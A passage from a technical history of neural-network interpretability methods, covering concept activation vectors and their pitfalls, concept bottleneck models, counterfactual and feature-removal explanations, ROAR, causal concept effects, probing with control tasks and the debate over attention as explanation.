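where A_k is the unit's activation at that pixel, T_k is the threshold from *Network Dissection*, and 1(·) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero, so the combination can hardly lose on the images used for training. On new images, it was at least as good as the best single unit for 76% of concepts in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and for 92% in the first. For some colours it scored up to four times as high. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

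The number of units needed depended on the concept. To decide whether an image contained a concept, about 15 units were enough for scenes, while performance on most other categories kept improving up to about 50. A single unit could also serve several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, concepts outnumbered units by more than ten to one, so some sharing was unavoidable, and about 15% of the units were each the best match for 20 or more concepts.

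Fong and Vedaldi also criticised the habit of illustrating a unit with the images that activate it most. In many images of a dog or a train, the best single unit never reached its threshold and so missed the object completely.

The two studies are compatible. From the third layer on, for about 80% of the concepts, units that matched a concept well by themselves also tended to receive large weights in the combination. Many units align with a concept more than a random direction would, but few capture it alone. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later had the same argument about language models, and some returned to analyzing single neurons.

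### Testing with concept activation vectors

A direction that detects stripes may still have no influence on the label "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to measure that influence, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Two of them, Been Kim and Justin Gilmer, also worked on the randomisation test for saliency maps, and the paper gives the failures of those maps as a motive. The method has five steps:

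1. The analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to tell them apart from the activations in one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector (CAV) v.
3. For each image x of a class, such as "zebra", the analyst calculates how fast the class score h changes when the layer's activations f(x) move a little in the direction v. This directional derivative is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
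4. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.
5. The analyst repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and uses a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

In the toy classifier, the gradient of the cat score with respect to the three neurons is (1.5, −1, 0). For a CAV of (0.8, 0, 0.6), the directional derivative is 1.2, so moving the activations slightly toward the concept raises the cat score. For a CAV of (0, 0, 1), the derivative is zero, so TCAV correctly shows that the third neuron has no effect on the score, which a probe could not show.

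The TCAV score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a concept that barely affects the output can score as high as one that dominates it. In the example, the cat score is a weighted sum of the neurons, so the derivative is the same for every picture and, unless it is zero, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues noted that other measures could take the derivative's size into account.

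The fifth step is necessary because any set of photographs, even a random one, produces a CAV. A meaningless CAV should push the class score up in some runs and down in others. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe a variant that compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which come from classifiers trained to separate one random set of images from another. This control is similar to testing saliency maps on a random network, except that it randomises the concept and keeps the trained network. With 500 runs, even a very small departure from 0.5 can be statistically significant.

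Kim and colleagues applied the method to two standard image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3. To compare textures for the class "zebra", they replaced the random photographs with images of the competing textures, so that the CAV for stripes separated them from dots and zigzags. In GoogLeNet, dots scored highly at one layer, but that result failed the significance test. Stripes were the most important texture in every layer that passed. Red was important for "fire engine" and, undesirably, the concept "female" was important for "apron". Thirty pictures of each concept were enough to find that arms mattered for "dumbbell", consistent with earlier visualisations that showed a dumbbell with an arm attached.

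These results are plausible, but agreement with expectations is weak evidence of faithfulness. A better test needs a network whose reasons are known.

### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues made such networks by writing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set every caption was correct, so a network could learn to recognize the word "cab" and ignore the vehicle. In three others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained one network on each set and tested it on photographs without captions. A network that relied on captions would do badly on this test, so one that stayed accurate must have used the picture.

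All four networks classified cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for a "picture" concept and a "caption" concept followed both patterns closely.

Fifty online workers then looked at saliency maps for two of the networks. The maps were made with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image. In each task, a worker saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

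The comparison favours TCAV, but it was not quite equal, because the workers had to interpret pictures while TCAV produced a number for exactly the two concepts in question. Nobody tested whether the workers would have drawn the right conclusion from TCAV scores, or whether an analyst would have thought to test for the captions without already suspecting them.

### Problems with the examples

In TCAV, an analyst defines a concept only through examples, and the results depend heavily on which examples are chosen. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that different example datasets led to very different explanations of the same model. They also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain, which casts doubt on the explanations.

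The choice of negative examples also affects a CAV's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for medical concepts in a network that diagnoses melanoma. With random skin images as negatives, the CAVs classified the concepts with only 50–65% accuracy. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%. CAVs for irrelevant features of the photographs, such as a ruler or dark corners, reached 80–90%.

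More examples do not always make TCAV scores more stable. *α-TCAV* (2026) shows that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, but the TCAV score need not stabilise in the same way. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measured the variance of the scores for striped, zigzagged and dotted textures and found that it fell at first and then levelled off as examples were added. The paper attributes this to images whose derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign, which affects the score because TCAV counts only signs.

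Correlated concepts cause a different error. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. The class depends only on stripes and triangles, yet red also received a high TCAV score. Red did not score highly in a network trained on pictures without this correlation. The CAV for red had pointed partly in the direction for triangles. The first network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues judged it unlikely to be using red. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red might still have raised its score for the class.

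The choice of layer can reverse the answer. In another of their networks, the concept "cross" counted in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. They proved that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on all inputs only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of the CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. They recommend testing several layers and checking how similar the CAVs of related concepts are.

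An attacker can also mislead the analyst by tampering with the concept images. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to these images can make stripes look irrelevant to a model's classification of zebras.

### Reading a concept and writing one

Even with perfect examples, TCAV would have another weakness. It uses a classifier's weights as the concept's direction, but those weights describe how to detect the concept, which is different from how the concept changes the activations.

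Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the concept c, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, plus some unrelated noise n. The second is the noise alone:

a₁ = c + n, a₂ = n

With n = 5, the activations are (5, 5) without the concept and (6, 5) with it. With n = 2, they are (2, 2) and (3, 2). The first activation alone isn't enough to detect the concept, because it can be 5 without the concept and 3 with it. The difference a₁ − a₂ always equals c, so a classifier learns the weights (1, −1). These weights differ from (1, 0), the change in activations when the concept is added to a picture, because the second weight is needed only to cancel the noise.

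A network's class score might depend on these activations in different ways, and the directional derivative then depends on which vector the analyst uses:

| Class score | Effect of adding the concept | Derivative along the weights (1, −1) | Derivative along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ − a₂ | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a₁ + 2a₂ | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Scaling the vectors to length 1 would not change the signs. TCAV would wrongly indicate that the irrelevant concept in the second row counts against the class, and that the concept in the third row lowers the score when it raises it.

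Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave the same example for brain recordings, with one channel that measures a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that measures only the heartbeat. Their concern was that a surgeon who trusted the weights might cut in the wrong place. In a second example, the best classifier gave twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the condition as to the channel that contained it. They called the weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears a pattern, and showed how to convert a filter w into its pattern p:

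p = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, each entry of p is the covariance of one activation with c, divided by the variance of c. That gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, since the noise is independent of the concept. They concluded that analysts can interpret the weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated with one another, and the channels in brain recordings hardly ever are.

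Explainable AI researchers learned this lesson early but did not apply it everywhere. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) used the distinction to explain single predictions, and shares an author, Sven Dähne, with the neuroimaging paper. Another of its authors, Been Kim, also co-wrote the TCAV paper, which was published six months later but still used classifier weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the two-channel example and describes the same problem in other common explanation methods.

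Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the correction to CAVs. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Martin and Weller had used this difference of means as a CAV in 2019, according to *α-TCAV*. Pahde and colleagues compared the difference of means with classifier weights in networks where they could add a concept to an image or remove it and record how the activations changed. At every convolutional layer they tested, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, but the classifier weights were better at separating images with and without the concept.

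They then computed TCAV scores for networks trained on synthetic birds, in which a single body part determined the species. The networks had to use that part, so a score of 0.5, which means no influence, would be wrong. In two of three network architectures, the difference of means found the strongest possible influence, while classifier weights understated it. In the third, both methods succeeded.

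The choice also affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues brightened some of the hand X-rays from one age group, so that networks learned to use brightness as a shortcut for age. They then retrained the networks with a penalty for using the brightness direction. With every test image brightened, retraining raised one network's accuracy from 46% to 61% using the difference of means, and to at most 50% using classifier weights. Its accuracy on normal images fell from 79% to 74%. In another network, some classifier weights worked better than the difference of means, perhaps because useful information was correlated with brightness.

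The difference of means removes noise unrelated to the concept, but it includes everything that tends to accompany the concept in the examples. If most of the striped photographs show animals, the vector will point partly towards animals. Classifier weights are still better for detecting whether a concept is present, but an analyst who wants to know what the concept does to the network, or to change it, needs the pattern. The same applies to the steering vectors that researchers later added to language models.

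### Building the concepts in

All these methods look for concepts in networks whose activations could be organised in any way. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), again including Been Kim, instead trained networks to use concepts that people had chosen. In these models, one part, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, and a second part, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). The idea was older, but earlier versions had been less accurate than ordinary networks.

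One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues trained f and g separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how closely the model must follow the human concepts.

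On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.42 grades, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.44. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The joint model also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes could recover them from the ordinary network, getting about 3% of the bird attributes wrong compared with 9% for the probes. The ordinary network therefore did not represent these concepts in a form that a linear classifier could fully recover, even though people had chosen them because they help with the task.

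A user can also correct the concepts and see how the prediction changes. Replacing the model's values for two X-ray concepts with a radiologist's reduced the error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But correcting the concepts in a joint model with a very small λ made its predictions slightly worse, because its internal values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) raised the related objection that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For instance, a unit named "wing colour" might rely on other parts of the picture that predict wing colour. The paper's evidence came from post hoc explanation methods, which can themselves be unfaithful, but even accurate concept predictions would not rule out the problem.

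The main drawback is that someone must choose the concepts and label them in the training data. Koh and colleagues considered letting information bypass the bottleneck when the list of concepts is incomplete. But a user who edited a concept could then no longer be sure of changing its whole effect on the prediction, because the bypass might also carry information about that concept.

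## 2017–2022: Counterfactuals and the choice of what replaces removed information

Researchers can use a gradient or a concept vector to predict how a model would respond to a change in its input, or they can make the change and run the model again. They call the altered input a counterfactual. Testing a counterfactual requires no access to the model's internals, but researchers have to choose what the altered input looks like, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

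### The nearest input with a different outcome

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what would have led to approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed answering with a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to the input that would produce the desired output. In their example, an applicant whose income was £30,000 would have received the loan if it had been £45,000. They were responding to a debate about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without forcing companies to reveal their algorithms.

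To find the counterfactual x′ for an input x, a program solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

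Suppose a lender's score is 0.02 for every £1,000 of income plus 0.1 for every year in the current job, and the lender approves anyone who scores 1.0. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for one year scores 0.7. Another £15,000 of income would close the gap, and so would three more years in the job. Which change is smaller depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggested

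d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median. If it is £10,000 for income and 1.5 years for time in the job, the two changes have distances of 1.5 and 2, so the program recommends a higher income. With λ = 100 it stops at £43,750, with λ = 1,000 at £44,875, and as λ grows it approaches £45,000. If time in the job had a deviation of 5 years instead, three more years would have a distance of only 0.6 and would become the explanation, although the model is the same.

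Wachter and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance and race restricted to the two values in the data, one student needed a grade-point average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4. With the distance above, the grade-point averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed.

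For two Black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the predictions are independent of race, because it gives only one set of changes that would alter the output, and race may still matter in others.

The same search on a photograph tends to find an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but that the model labels differently. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that a counterfactual must be a possible input as well as close to the original, and that researchers could not yet rely on the method for images.

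### Three ways to remove a feature

Many explanation methods remove part of the input and measure how much the output changes. A standard network cannot run with a pixel missing, so the method must substitute another value. Suppose a model computes f = 3x, and the average of x in the data is 1.9. For the input x = 2, the output is 6.

| Replacement for x | New output | Effect of removal | Question it answers |
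|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 | How much does the output change if x is zero? |
| The average, 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.3 | How much does it matter that x is 2 here and not its usual value? |
| A prediction from the other features, say 2 | 6 | 0 | What does x add to what the other features already reveal? |

All three effects are correct. Zero is a sensible replacement if it means that something is absent, as in a count of missed payments, but a pixel value of zero means black, which is still a colour.

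Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, made this choice explicit. They looked for the smallest region of an image whose deletion would stop a network from recognising the object. A mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (replace), and a program adjusts it to minimise

λ × (total amount deleted) + (class score of the altered image)

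Fong and Vedaldi tried replacing the removed part of the image with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. The search often found a mask that confused the network without removing the object. In one photograph, the mask added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky and left the pole that it should have deleted. Constant colours and noise caused this more easily than blurring, because they create sharp contrasts. They therefore used a coarse, smooth mask and shifted it slightly at random during the search, so that it could not depend on exact pixel positions.

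The masks could reveal surprising evidence. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce, perhaps because the training pictures with that label contained more spoons than jars. Anyone can check such an effect by blurring the region and running the network again, but this tests only the effect of blurring. Fong and Vedaldi argued that an explanation's meaning depends largely on what the change to the input means.

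### Filling the gap with something plausible

A blurred patch in a sharp photograph is still unusual. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the missing region with content from a generative model, which continues the surrounding textures and shapes. Ideally, the classifier's output without a region r is its average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

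p(c | rest of image) = E[ p(c | rest of image, x_r) ]

Here c is the class, and the average runs over possible contents x_r drawn from their distribution given the rest of the image. A generative model approximates that distribution.

One study compared replacements by removing random pixels from 1,000 images, which should leave most objects recognisable. Filling the gaps with either of two learned generative models preserved the classifier's confidence in the correct label much better than using blurring, noise or an average colour. Much of the drop in confidence with the cruder methods therefore comes from the replacement itself.

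Chang and colleagues then searched for small regions that were enough for the classifier to recognise the object. They preferred this to searching for regions whose removal would destroy recognition, because almost any odd pattern can raise the probability of one of the 999 wrong classes, while few will raise the probability of the right one. With the strongest generator, the maps were more compact and contained fewer stray marks. However, boxes fitted around these maps matched human-drawn boxes less often than boxes from blurring did, with an error rate of 57.0% compared with 51.6%. Chang and colleagues did not consider this a failure, since a classifier may need only part of an object or may use the background.

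They acknowledged that the explanations can only be as good as the generative model. Even a perfect generator has a drawback for some purposes. If the mask covers half of a dog, the generator may draw the missing half again, and the score will barely fall even if the classifier relied on that half. As in the last row of the table, the effect is small because the rest of the image already implies the missing part.

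### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers also use removal to test saliency maps, by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and checking whether accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that this test can be misleading. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network could not use it in such unfamiliar images.

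Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore includes retraining. For each saliency method, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch and averaged their accuracy. Replacing the pixels that a good map scores highest should reduce accuracy the most. They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the uninformative features were removed first, so a ranking that put them first seemed to have found important features. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

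The results on ImageNet after removing 90% of the pixels were as follows. Lower accuracy is better.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.4% |

Deleting pixels at random lowered accuracy more than deleting the pixels that three popular methods ranked highest. Part of the problem was again the sign of the scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that strong negative evidence also counted as important, the three methods slightly beat the random ranking. VarGrad, which adds noise to the image 15 times and takes the variance of the gradients, did far better, and so did an average of squared gradients. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but noticed that these two methods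 seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

That observation may explain much of the result. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can reconstruct a picture from scattered pixels but cannot fill in one large hole from its edges. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random deletion on photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about a model. With 90% of the image gone, retrained networks were 62% accurate if the deleted pixels were scattered and 5% accurate if they formed one rectangle.

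They then blurred saliency maps before running the test. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the result of a variant called ROAD in 78 of 81. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that a map reveals more about the model.

Retraining can also introduce new clues, because the new network can detect where pixels are missing, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network might also learn to use features that the original one ignored. ROAR measures how much information about the label survives in the damaged images, which is only indirect evidence about the original network.

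### When the model has never seen the replacement

The usual objection to removing features without retraining is that accuracy may fall because of either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this unconvincing for a single trained model, because replacing the features clearly caused the change in that model's output. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model.

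Hase and colleagues also objected that explanations relying on inputs unlike any in training are socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on such inputs the model's output depends largely on other things, such as its random initial weights. Suppose a researcher trains the language model BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's special mask token. Each explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask, which never appeared in the sentiment data. If the model gives "superb" a 95% probability of being positive and the mask 90%, the word seems unimportant. If different initial weights had led the model to give the mask 20%, the same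 word would seem decisive.

They removed the same random words from sentences in five ways and measured accuracy to see which replacements disturb a model least. The best two methods were using the mask token and hiding the words from the model's attention heads. Replacing word vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse on film reviews. Averaging over plausible words from a language model, the text equivalent of the infilling used for images, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered text is to the model, because a fluent replacement can change the meaning. For example, "dull" fits as naturally as "superb" in "the film was ___".

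Hase and colleagues' solution was to make the replacements familiar by adding, during training, a second copy of every example with 50–95% of its words removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points. The training also changed the apparent quality of explanations. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The average reduction was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the specially trained ones, because confidence is easier to reduce when the altered text is unfamiliar.

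This remedy requires a decision before training, so it cannot help someone who has to explain an existing model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B learns to write by filling in masked tokens, so a mask is a normal input that carries no information about the missing word. Julius Adebayo, one of the team, had earlier led the work on the randomisation test for saliency maps.

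### The effect of a single concept

Pixels and words are small units, and people often ask about larger ones. Suppose cars and bicycles usually appear together in the training photographs. A concept method may report that cars matter to the label "bicycle", even if erasing the cars would change nothing. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such a method ought to measure:

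CaCE = E[ f(image) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(image) | do(C = 0) ]

The notation do(C = 1) means that someone adds the concept to each image and leaves everything else alone. Comparing images that happen to contain the concept with those that do not gives a different number. In one experiment, a network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. A perfect classifier that ignores colour will answer "horizontal" for 60% of red bars and 40% of the others, a difference of 0.2. Goyal and colleagues measured a difference of 0.21 when they compared red bars with the others, and an effect of 0.00 when they recoloured the bars.

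Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) gave colour a score of 0.76 on the same task. With a stronger correlation, 90% to 10%, the network still ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0. The two scales are not directly comparable, because TCAV ignores the size of an effect, but its score would still mislead a user who reads it as a measure of importance. Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, was one of the paper's authors.

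Nobody can recolour most real concepts so neatly. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to draw images with a given concept switched on or off. One version drew both images of each pair from scratch, and the other altered a real image. They tested both versions where they could also measure the true effect:

| Task and correlation | True effect | Both images generated | Real image altered |
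|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object pasted into 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Generating both images gave an estimate close to the true effect, while altering a real image gave only about half of it. A generator also learns from correlated data, so it may add a car when someone wants only a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggested two checks: a concept identical to the label should have a large effect, and a random, meaningless concept should have none. Passing both checks does not prove that an estimate is right.

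### Editing text

People can edit a sentence much more easily than a photograph. In 2019 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked online workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did poorly on the revised ones, which suggested that they had relied on words that merely accompanied the sentiment. Adding the revised reviews to the training data, a practice known as counterfactual augmentation, reduced the problem. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to testing with contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to test examples, usually altering the correct answer, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

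Other researchers automated the editing. MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, masks words that matter to a classifier and has a language model replace them, searching for the smallest edit that changes the label to a chosen alternative. This adapts Wachter and colleagues' search to text, using the language model to keep the result readable. Polyjuice, by Wu and colleagues, generates many kinds of edit, such as negating a sentence or changing a quantity, without trying to change a particular classifier's decision.

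CausaLM, which Feder and Shalit worked on with colleagues after CaCE, trains a copy of BERT to forget a concept instead of writing new text without it. It then compares predictions made from the altered and unaltered representations. This comparison assumes that the extra training removes that concept and little else, and it involves two different models.

*CEBaB* (2022) provides human edits for testing such estimates. Crowdworkers rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambience or noise). The measured effect is the change in a classifier's output between the original and edited reviews, and an explanation method has to estimate it. If the predicted rating falls from 4 stars to 2.5 when the service becomes bad, the measured effect is −1.5, and an estimate of −0.5 is wrong by 1. This tests estimates of an effect's size as well as its direction. The measured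 effect may not come from the intended aspect alone, because a worker who rewrites a sentence about rude waiters may also change its tone or length.

### Stating the replacement

Feature attribution is still widely used. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project and found that 71% had used feature attribution, employing 16 different techniques between them. Many of these techniques compare the input with some replacement, whether or not the user chose it, so an importance score has no definite meaning until the replacement is known.

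Two models can also look alike under a natural replacement and different under an unnatural one. In the earlier example, suppose x always lies between 1.8 and 2.0 in the data. One model computes 3x everywhere. Another computes 3x when x is at least 1, and outputs 10 otherwise. The two models give the same output on every real input, and replacing x = 2 with the average gives an effect of 0.3 for both. Replacing it with zero gives 6 for the first model and −4 for the second, only because their outputs differ at zero, a value that never occurs in the data. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later faced the same choice inside the network, when they replaced activations with zero, an average or the value from another input.

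## 2018–2022: Language researchers move from probes to causal mediation

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were replacing activations inside language models before mechanistic interpretability researchers began studying them. In 2018, NLP researchers' standard tool was still the probe, which only reads activations. Over the next few years, they found that accurate probes could mislead, debated whether attention weights explain a prediction, and adopted causal mediation analysis, a method from the study of causation that traces an effect through a network. This method became the basis of activation patching.

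### What a probe learns

A typical probe predicts a word's label, such as its part of speech, from the vector h_i that one layer of the model produces for that word. The simplest probe is linear:

p(label | h_i) = softmax(A h_i + b)

Training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b, not the model's own weights. Other probes add one or two hidden layers so they can find information a linear probe would miss. If a probe labelled new sentences accurately, researchers often concluded that the layer represented parts of speech.

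But the probe is a trained model, and it may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the vectors preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, for example by memorising that "dog" is a noun.

In 2018 Zhang and Bowman found that probes predicted parts of speech almost as well from an untrained recurrent network as from trained ones. A network with random weights scrambles its input but still gives each word a recognisable vector, so a probe can memorise the word's part of speech. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data, which made memorising harder. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many badly designed probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained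 ones.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it would then be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

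They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons is almost as good at a meaningless one. Shrinking it to 10 neurons lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points and made it much less able to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most common way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

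High accuracy on a control task shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, although it may not have. Hewitt and Liang found some signs in the larger probe's mistakes that the probe itself was influencing the results. It often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate clues for proper nouns and plurals in a way that the linear probe could not.

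Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. The second layer barely beat the untrained network on accuracy, but it had the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has learned about grammar.

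If control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can identify words from a layer, the measure has a weakness, because it reflects the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech, so it appeared to be the least selective of those tested. Another experiment in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a model's vectors cannot contain the information needed for a random task.

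Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as a baseline for probes, and recent papers adapt them to whatever shortcut a probe might exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track the state of simple formal problems, such as whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Most of the probes were almost perfectly accurate, while controls trained on labels shuffled between sequences did no better than guessing from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation into another run would succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early positions, so the paper shuffled the labels within each position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat their controls. Both papers cite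 Hewitt and Liang, so they inherited this lesson rather than rediscovering it.

### The dispute over attention

Attention seemed to offer an explanation that required no probe. In the text classifiers of the time, a recurrent network produced a vector h_t for each word, and an attention layer gave each vector a weight α_t, with the weights adding up to 1. The prediction was

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

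where θ is a list of learned weights and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers often coloured the words by their attention weights and presented the picture as the model's reasons.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested two consequences of that reading, that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance and that different weights should lead to different predictions. The first test used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. On posts from two sports newsgroups, both correlations were around 0.1. In a simpler classifier that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both datasets.

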